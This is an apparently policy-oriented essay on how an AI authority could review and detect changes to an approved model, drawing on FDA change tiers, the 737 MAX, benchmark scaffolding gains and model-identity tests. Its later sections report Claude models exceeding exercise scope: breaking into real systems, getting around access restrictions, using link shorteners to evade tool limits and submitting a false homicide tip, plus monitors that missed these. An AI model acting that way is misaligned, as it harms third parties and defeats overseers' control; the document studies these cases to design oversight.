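Scaffolding has produced some of the largest recent gains without any change to the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), switching on two memory settings raised the score to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the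 model produced to about a sixth. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

Outside researchers got a much higher score from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. With this software, the model scored 95.35%. The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used a higher effort setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games in advance. But the model scored only 13.3% with the standard setup at the highest effort setting, so the rerun cannot account for most of the gain.

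The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that ARC Prize defended its plain setup by saying that leaving out company-specific settings makes comparisons fair. This is reasonable for ranking models. But an authority has to know what people can do with one particular model, and testing it with the best available setup is more informative for that purpose.

The weights matter too. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 99.9% in September 2026, and The Next Web ran an article titled *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" means scaffolding). But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with the same kind of memory two months earlier. The two scores come from different sets of games, so the comparison is loose, but new weights almost certainly made much of the difference.

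A model can also use one tool to build others. In a separate experiment described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra could run its own code in a closed environment. It wrote a set of programs for each game, including separate ones for navigation, combat and moving patrols in a maze. If an authority lets M run code, it is in effect approving whatever M can build with code, and a list of M's tools made at approval will soon be incomplete.

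The size of these gains depends on what was limiting the model. Memory helped a great deal in games where the model had been forgetting what it learned. In the hacking tests on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave the model a web browser, but browsing turned up something useful for the task only 4% of the time. Adding a browser therefore doesn't raise every model's score by a fixed number of points, so M needs to be tested with its overnight browser.

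### More computation and more copies

A developer or customer can often choose how long a model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, on the standard setup, scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted memory, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Reasoning time hardly mattered once the model had good memory, so an authority that tests each change separately can badly misjudge their combined effect.

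Extra computation can be expensive relative to what it adds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on an older puzzle test, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation. But higher effort settings do not always cost more. Astra's full run on the standard setup cost about $38,000 at low effort and $26,000 at maximum, perhaps because better reasoning wasted fewer moves. This makes a cap on spending per request a poor substitute for a test.

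Outside firms can also improve a model in this way. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Poetiq, a small company, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54% by having the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, which required no changes from Google. The cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to about $30.

Repeated attempts help less when the model lacks the skill. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions several times and took the most common answer, which did not help. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker on a live network would probably attract attention long before that, but someone searching published code for flaws could make as many attempts as they can afford.

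Several copies of a model can also split up a task. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one Claude model directing several others outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal research tests. The group processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a public test of web research, Anthropic found that the amount of text processed explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the benefit of extra copies may come from extra computation. A customer running 50 copies might look to M's developer like 50 busy users. The approval would need to limit the number of copies, because M's weights can't restrict how many are run.

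### Release of weights

Releasing the weights adds no ability by itself, but it lets anyone with enough hardware make all the other changes without telling the developer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore calls for developers to assess a range of possible later versions before release instead of a single system. It treats testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary.

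Evaluators usually judge the added danger of a model by comparing it with models people can already download. Wallace and colleagues used this comparison and concluded that gpt-oss added little risk. They also pointed out that it can miss a gradual rise, in which each release adds a little risk until the whole field reaches a dangerous level. An authority therefore needs an absolute limit as well.

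### New ability or late discovery

A better score after a change does not prove that the change created the ability. In November 2026 GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explained that the original had been running in a long-reasoning mode, in which it repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. With that mode off, which is the default, the unedited model scored 44–52%. The edit had mostly repaired a fault in a model that already had the mathematical ability.

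Reviewers can tell a newly discovered ability from a newly gained one by running the approved version under the conditions that produced the new result. The ability is old if that version can do the same thing with the tools and access it had at approval; otherwise, the system has gained it. Some cases fall in between, particularly those involving scaffolding. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have scored 95% on the standard setup, but any customer able to send it requests could have written the software that got it there. Approving M for use with customers' own software therefore means accepting the abilities that such software can bring out, whether or not the reviewers looked for them.

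Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to training away its refusals and giving it a browser. The training exposed knowledge that the model already had, while the browser supplied information that it may not have had. On one test the released model had scored zero because it would not answer, and an authority that took the score to mean the model lacked the knowledge would have been badly wrong.

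A rule that applies only when something changes does not cover abilities that are discovered after approval in an unchanged model. Suppose that 14 months after M's approval, a customer finds that M can uncover serious flaws in banking software if it works on the problem for long enough. M's version, safeguards, tools and access all match the approved baseline. The developer has made no update for the authority to compare with that baseline, and there is no date on which it should have given notice. Even lowering the threshold for a "large" change to zero would not help, because nothing has changed.

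Such discoveries are likely because reviewers have a few weeks with a model, while its users may have years. Techniques invented after the review also work on older models. More demanding initial tests would catch some of these abilities, but not all. Credible evidence that M can do more than is recorded in its baseline should therefore be enough to reopen the review, even if the evidence comes from a customer and the developer has not changed M since approval.

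## Deciding which changes need a new review

An authority that reopened Model M's review after every change would spend much of its time on trivial corrections. Regulators of drugs and medical devices avoid this by sorting changes by the harm they could do. The manufacturer can make the least risky changes on its own but needs permission before making the riskiest.

### Three tiers for drugs

When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the formula, manufacturing process and label. The company must then tell the FDA about any change the approval does not already allow for. Under 21 CFR 314.70 (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*), when it must do so depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's quality in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness.

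| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get approval before selling the changed drug | A new formula or sterilisation method |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA and wait 30 days, or for some changes start as soon as the FDA receives the notice | A container change that does not affect quality; a stronger warning on the label |
| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Removal of a colouring; a replacement machine of the same design |

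The company chooses the tier, but during the 30 days the FDA can tell it that the change needs prior approval. If the FDA rejects a change after the company has started selling the changed drug, it can order the company to stop. Even for a minor manufacturing change, the company has to assess the effects before it ships the changed drug.

The tier also depends on the direction of the change. A company can add a well-supported warning to most parts of the label immediately, but it generally needs approval to remove one. This rule would work well for AI safeguards. M's developer could tighten its misuse filter immediately but would need approval to loosen it.

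Some changes are too large for any tier. For drug applications that rely partly on other people's research, changing the active ingredient makes the product a different drug, and the company has to apply again. An AI authority needs a similar limit, so that a developer cannot replace M with an unrelated model and call it an update.

The words "substantial", "moderate" and "minimal" are vague, but drug makers have decades of experience with which manufacturing changes cause problems. AI developers have much less experience of this kind, so an AI authority would be wise to start with more changes in the upper tiers and move them down as it learns which ones are harmless.

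### Change plans for medical devices

The riskiest medical devices need full premarket approval, and the maker generally has to file a supplement for any later change that affects safety or effectiveness. Most AI devices take a quicker route called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) counted 168 AI devices for 2024, of which 159 took this route. The maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use.

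These rules suit a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore added section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists planned changes and explains how the maker will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission.

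The plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA staff reissued in August 2025:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether software will make it automatically.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
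- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans for signs of a lung-scarring disease, shows how a plan works in practice. The FDA authorised version 1 and its plan in 2024. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required statistical evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, and version 2 passed easily. It found 44.6% of the patients with the disease, against 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, against 86.6%.

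The updated version correctly identified three more patients in each group, which could be chance. The team, which included staff of the company that makes Fibresolve, acknowledged that the two versions were not statistically distinguishable. The comparison with version 1 matters more to a regulator than the small gain. But a 10-point margin is wide, and a maker that tests successive updates on the same 300 patients may gradually fit its software to them. An AI authority should keep some of its tests secret and replace them regularly.

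The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize it.

Few makers have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported by Eglovitch, 2026, in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). For 2024 alone, Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two teams counted different sets of devices, so the figures are hard to reconcile, but a large majority of devices had no plan in either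 count. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why so few makers have one. One possible reason is that many makers don't know far enough ahead which changes they will want.

That would be a bigger problem for M's developer. Fibresolve does one job, so its maker can describe an update in a sentence and test it against known diagnoses. Further training might change how M performs on thousands of tasks. A plan for M could still cover narrow, routine work, such as adding a new programming language or converting the weights to a more compact format. It should exclude changes that weaken safeguards or give M new powers to act.

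### Chains of similar devices

A 510(k) device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up until a new device is very different from the original. Critics call this predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a 2010 critique of US device reviews, gives the example of a test that identifies where a cancer began. Its predicate was software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and the predicate of that software was a screening test for illegal drugs. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database.

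AI devices have formed similar chains. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the ancestry of 98 AI devices that help radiologists find or diagnose disease. The 25 that made or supported a diagnosis all descended from two originals. The FDA accepted one of these, OsteoDetect, which detects broken bones, as the predicate for Transpara, which detects breast cancer. Transpara's descendants include a detector for prostate cancer. In the other family, a program that detects heart disease on ultrasound descends from one that detects breast lesions.

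The remaining 73 devices, which sort urgent scans or mark suspicious areas, showed no such mismatch. A dissimilar device in the chain of predicates does not prove that a new device works badly, since the FDA also looks at the new device's own test results. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) covered clearances from 2019 to 2021 and found that tasks often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, but that only a few recalls might have involved the AI. The evidence of predicate creep is therefore much stronger than the evidence of injury. However, a fault can pass down the chain, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that has been recalled.

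Congress used section 515C to guard against one form of creep. If a maker has changed a device under a plan, only the version from before those changes can serve as a predicate until the FDA clears the changed version in a later submission. An AI authority could copy this rule by not letting a developer use an unreviewed update of M as the starting point for the next comparison.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

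Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company gives software more power after assessing its safety. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS also no longer needed the g-force signal, so a single faulty angle sensor could set it off.

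Boeing decided that the hazard rating could stay the same. The US transport department's inspector general found in 2020 that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the new limit, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's full effect hard to recognise.

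The 2.5-degree limit applied only to each activation, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing's assessment had not accounted for repeated activations. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

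Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within about three seconds. According to a US House committee's final report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including faulty maintenance and missing information in the pilots' manual, so a new safety assessment might not have prevented the crash, but it would have given the FAA's engineers a reason to ask what happens when a single sensor fails.

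The case supports requiring a new assessment when a system gains more power to act, even if its underlying software changes little. It also shows that a limit on each action is not enough if the system can repeat the action. If M may spend up to $100 on cloud computing without asking anyone, the approval should also specify how often.

### What could trigger a new review of an AI model

Added computation is the easiest trigger to check, because the developer knows the figure in advance and an auditor can compare it with the computing bills. The European Commission applies this kind of test to firms that modify someone else's model. The threshold is usually one third of the original training computation, which for M would be 10^26 operations. But fine-tuning or better scaffolding can add a lot of ability with little computation. A developer can also split a large training run into several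 updates, each below the limit. Counting all computation since approval would prevent that, but the developer could still train M on a stronger model's answers and leave the stronger model's training out of the total.

A test of dangerous capability measures much more directly what the authority wants to know. However, it misses any ability it does not cover, and a developer can keep the score down by testing M with poor tools or too little time. Random error can also hide a real gain. Suppose an update truly adds 6 points, a gain of 5 triggers review, and the error in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 2 points. A single test will then show a gain below 5 about 31% of the time. If the developer can run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the chance of escaping review rises to about 67%. The authority should fix the number of runs beforehand and see all the results.

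Some harmful updates, such as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, add no new ability. To catch them, the authority can compare how the old and new versions answer a large set of ordinary and difficult requests. This comparison will still miss rare behaviour, and a harmless change of tone may trigger a review. If the developer knows which requests are in the set, it can train M to answer them as before while its other answers change.

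Weakened safeguards are a good trigger for a new review because this trigger doesn't require proof that the model has become more capable. But "weakened" is hard to define. A developer can keep its misuse filter but make it less sensitive, so the authority has to measure how many harmful requests get through as well as check that the filter exists. This trigger also misses a safeguard that hasn't changed but no longer works, perhaps because someone has published a way around it.

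The authority can see new tools and new access in a product's settings, so it doesn't need a test to know that M can now send email. The developer may avoid a new review by asking for approval of a general connector, through which customers can later attach almost anything. It would be better to record what M may do, such as spend money, alter files or work unsupervised, than to list the products it can connect to, although this would still miss tools that M writes for itself.

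All these triggers depend on somebody making or noticing a change. A fixed expiry date, say two years after approval, also forces a review of an unchanged model whose users have discovered new abilities. But it doesn't trigger a review of changes made before that date, and a developer can hold back a large update until just after renewal. If many approvals expire together, an overworked authority may renew them with little scrutiny.

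Because these triggers have different weaknesses, an authority should use several and let any one of them reopen the review. Computation, tools and safeguard settings are easy to check at every update, and these checks can help officials decide which updates need the more demanding capability and behaviour tests.

### Five updates of three points

Suppose a model scored 40 on a test of dangerous tasks when the authority approved it. The rules require a new review after a gain of 5 points or more. The developer then releases five updates that each add 3 points.

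| Update | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | 15 |

Measured against the previous version, the trigger never fires. Measured against the approved baseline, it fires at the second update.

The authority then has to decide which score to compare later updates against. If it approves the second update and makes 46 the new baseline, the fourth update, which scores 6 points higher, will trigger another review. Two reviews for five updates is a fairly light burden. But each reviewer sees a gain of only 6 points and may find it acceptable, so M can still drift a long way with the authority's consent. To prevent this, the authority could also set a ceiling of, say, 50 points that only a full new application can raise.

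Statisticians have studied a similar problem in medical software, where a product could slowly get worse as it is updated. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a diagnostic program with two measures of accuracy and allowed each update to be up to 5 points worse on either. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell, so both dropped by 1.25 points over every two updates. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures decline significantly. Policies that compared each update with all earlier approved versions kept the decline under control.

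In another simulation, Feng and colleagues showed that comparing updates only with the original version can also fail. The program first improved considerably, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Even the worse updates looked acceptable compared with the original, so the policy approved nearly every update.

This suggests that M's capabilities and safeguards should be compared with different versions. For dangerous capability, the right reference is the approved baseline, since returning to that level after a temporary drop makes M no more dangerous than it was at approval. For safeguards, the authority should use the best version it has accepted. If M's filter blocked 90% of harmful requests at approval and 98% after an improvement, an update that blocks 91% would pass against the baseline even though it lets through more than four times as many harmful requests as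 the version it replaces. But a developer may hesitate to strengthen a filter if it can't easily undo the change, so the authority should allow a small margin and let the developer apply to loosen a filter that blocks too much legitimate work.

The test can also go out of date. Feng and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the patients stay much the same over time, a limitation that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) set out to address. M's users and attackers will certainly change, so the developer should keep a working copy of the approved version and run it alongside each update on the current test, instead of comparing the update's score with one from two years ago.

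### Sorting Model M's other changes

The drug tiers translate fairly easily into three categories for M. The developer can make a free change at once and list it in an annual report. For a notify change, the developer sends the authority a description and test results, then waits 30 days unless the change only makes M safer. A wait change needs the authority's decision first.

| Change to Model M | Category | Reason |
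|---|---|---|
| A new layout for the chat page | Free | It does not affect what M can do |
| Conversion of the weights to a more compact format | Free, if M passes the agreed tests | The file changes but M's answers barely do |
| A stricter misuse filter | Notify, with an immediate start | It reduces risk, though it may block some legitimate work |
| A tool that reads a customer's own code but cannot alter it | Notify | It gives M new information but little power to act |
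| A longer time limit for reasoning | Notify, or wait if dangerous-task scores pass the trigger | The effect depends on what was limiting M |
| A browser that runs overnight without supervision | Wait | It breaks a condition of the approval |
| A cheaper filter that lets more harmful requests through | Wait | It weakens a safeguard |
| Public release of the weights | Wait, with a full new application | Nobody can reverse it |

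A change's category should depend on test results as well as on the type of change. Converting M to a compact format, for example, is usually harmless, but it could damage the training that makes M refuse certain requests. The developer should have to run the agreed tests before release, and a bad result should move the change up a category.

Because changes can reinforce each other, the authority should classify a whole release by its most serious change and test the version customers will get. Otherwise, a developer could divide a risky release into pieces that each qualify for a lower category.

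### Security fixes and the cost of waiting

The most serious practical objection to requiring new reviews is that they take time, during which attackers could exploit a flaw. Almarie and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise an AI device in 2024. If M's developer updates it every six weeks, nearly four updates would come due in that time. Suppose someone finds a phrase that makes M ignore its safeguards and posts it online. If the fix had to wait 162 days for review, M would be exposed for more than five months, and the review requirement would have made it less safe.

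Review also costs money, which is harder on small developers than on large ones. Developers may delay useful improvements or save them up for one large release that is harder to test. The FDA also has many products to review. *AEGIS* puts the total at over 1,500 authorised AI devices by June 2026. An AI authority would probably review far fewer frontier models, but each would be much more complicated.

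A scheme can solve much of this problem by allowing emergency changes and reviewing them afterwards, as the FDA does with new drug warnings. M's developer could release the fix immediately, notify the authority the same day and send test results within two weeks. The authority would then have 30 days to accept the fix or order something different. Restoring the old version could bring back the security hole, so the authority also needs the power to require a temporary restriction, such as switching off the affected tool.

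Developers will be tempted to call ordinary updates emergencies. The emergency exception should therefore cover only changes needed to fix a specific danger, and new features should go through the normal process. The developer should have to describe the danger in its notice, and should lose the exception if the test results don't arrive on time. If it uses the exception every month, officials should ask why its normal testing keeps missing serious problems.

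The exception works best for fixes outside the weights, such as a new filter or a blocked connection, because the developer can usually predict what these fixes will do and undo them quickly. Retraining M to resist the phrase is riskier, since even a small round of training can change unrelated behaviour. The developer could block the phrase with a filter on the first day and test the retrained version as usual while the filter is in place.

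## Detecting unapproved changes and responding to them

Rules about notice and review work only if the authority learns of a change. The developer may hide a change, misjudge it or fail to notice it. The authority then needs another way to find out that the model in service is no longer the one it approved, and no single method catches every form of drift.

| Method | Drift it can catch | Access it needs | Main weakness |
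|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | A changed version, whatever the effect | The machines that run the model | Shows nothing outside the files it covers |
| Statistical identity test | A changed version or a cheaper substitute | A customer account and a trusted reference | Misses rare changes and raises false alarms |
| Scheduled evaluation | New capability, even in an unchanged model | The whole system, with good tools | Months can pass between rounds |
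| Usage records | New uses and unusually heavy use | The developer's logs | Huge volume, gaps and loss of privacy |
| Incident reports | Any drift that causes noticeable harm | A legal duty to report | Nobody reports what nobody has noticed |
| Inspection | All three forms, including a new holder | Servers, documents and staff | Few inspectors, often with limited access |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | A protected channel to the authority | Few people know, and they risk their jobs |

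### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The authority can therefore record M's fingerprint at approval without holding the weights, so it doesn't need to guard them.

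A mismatch proves that the file has changed but not that the change matters. It makes sense for the authority to keep a list of the fingerprints of every version the developer has reported, and to investigate any fingerprint that is not on it.

Fingerprints can also match after an unapproved change. A developer can fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file, called an adapter, without changing the original weights. The fingerprints should therefore cover every file the servers load, including system instructions and filter settings. The developer could also show the inspector the approved file while sending customers' requests to a different one, so the inspector should choose a working server at random and calculate the fingerprint there. Some recent processors can produce a signed record of the software running on them, which might eventually let inspectors do this check remotely.

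### Testing a model from outside

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out how a customer can check a model's identity from its answers alone. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, even two identical models give different answers, so the test compares groups of answers. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of one), averages the counts, and calculates:

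difference = average within the reference group + average within the service's group − 2 × average across the groups

If both groups come from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. Suppose two 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average when they come from the same group, but at only 9 when they come from different groups. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference that large.

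With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after the model had been trained on 1,000 examples in a single pass. This held even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. That is encouraging because an authority can't know in advance what a developer has trained M on.

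In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some of the 11 providers may have compressed the model or set it up badly rather than acted dishonestly.

An authority could also compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. It could collect many of M's answers at approval, keep the prompts secret and resend some of them each month. It would not need the weights, but it could add prompts later only if someone kept the approved version running.

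A provider might recognise the tester and answer its queries with the approved model. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test, until researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose queries are hard to tell from normal traffic, though the tester must run an authentic copy of the model for comparison. An authority should also buy access through ordinary customer accounts.

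Two studies from 2026 look at resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that the "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" sold by one unofficial reseller gave answers statistically different from the official models'. *KBF* tests models with questions at the edge of their knowledge, where one model remembers a fact and another doesn't. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution, but with so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *KBF* uses the official service as its reference, so it could expose a dishonest reseller of M, but if M's own developer changed the model, the reference would change too.

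A provider can also send only a fraction of requests to another model. To catch this, *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely each answer would be from the claimed model, adjusts the whole batch for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still look unlikely. A test takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching it in 13 of 16 test conditions. Adapted versions of the Gao and Zhu tests caught no substitutions in the short-answer trials.

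But in one setting *API-TAIL* missed the substitution every time, even with 400 requests. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. This is worrying because scope drift often involves two closely related versions. However, a developer that updates M will normally switch all its traffic, which is easier to detect. *API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights, so to check M, the authority would have to run it wherever the developer keeps the approved copy.

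A monthly test with a 6.9% false-alarm rate has about a 58% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once a year. A failed test should therefore lead to a second test and a request for records before any penalty. Identity tests of this kind also would not reveal that a hospital has started using M or that an investor has bought the developer.

### Testing again on a schedule

Scheduled evaluations can find a new ability in a model that nobody has altered if the evaluators have access to the whole system, good scaffolding and a version without its filters.

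Timing is a weakness of outside review, because a model can change before the review appears. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. The review appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If M were updated every six weeks, it would have changed twice in that time.

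Evaluators also have to repeat their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the exercise three times would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

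### Searching the developer's own records

Request logs are the best evidence of a new use such as the hospital's, but someone has to search them. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests this is difficult even for a company examining its own tests.

In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It says the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, and that it discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other incident as serious.

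The wider search is reassuring, but it came seven months after the January incident. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When it tested new monitors on the old incidents, those that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident, because that reasoning led them to treat everything as a simulation.

Monitors that block an action as it happens did better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built these monitors after the incidents, so their success on those incidents is only modest evidence that they would catch something new.

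A safeguard can also stop covering part of a model's traffic without anyone removing it. Filters meant to prevent Claude from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An inspector who checked only whether the filters existed would have missed this gap. An authority should ask how many requests each filter screened and compare that number with the total.

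### Incident reports and the false murder tip

An incident report can reveal any kind of drift, provided that somebody notices the harm. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
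- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

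Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective had seen it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

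If the developer had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, its report would have been due by 1 October, only six days earlier than it reported. The deadline would not have shortened the ten weeks before discovery. To shorten that period, an authority would have to require developers to review logs of risky activity within a fixed time, such as a week for any test connected to the internet.

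### Inspectors and insiders

An inspector can compare a company's public statements with what its internal documents show. METR did some of this with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

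That is a strong argument for giving inspectors internal documents. However, Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but another company might use such a right differently.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. The last point seems enough to rule out calling the arrangement supervision, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The access still has some value, because METR published its disagreement about the early-warning threshold. An AI authority could make similar access a condition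 of approval, so that withdrawing it would put the developer in breach.

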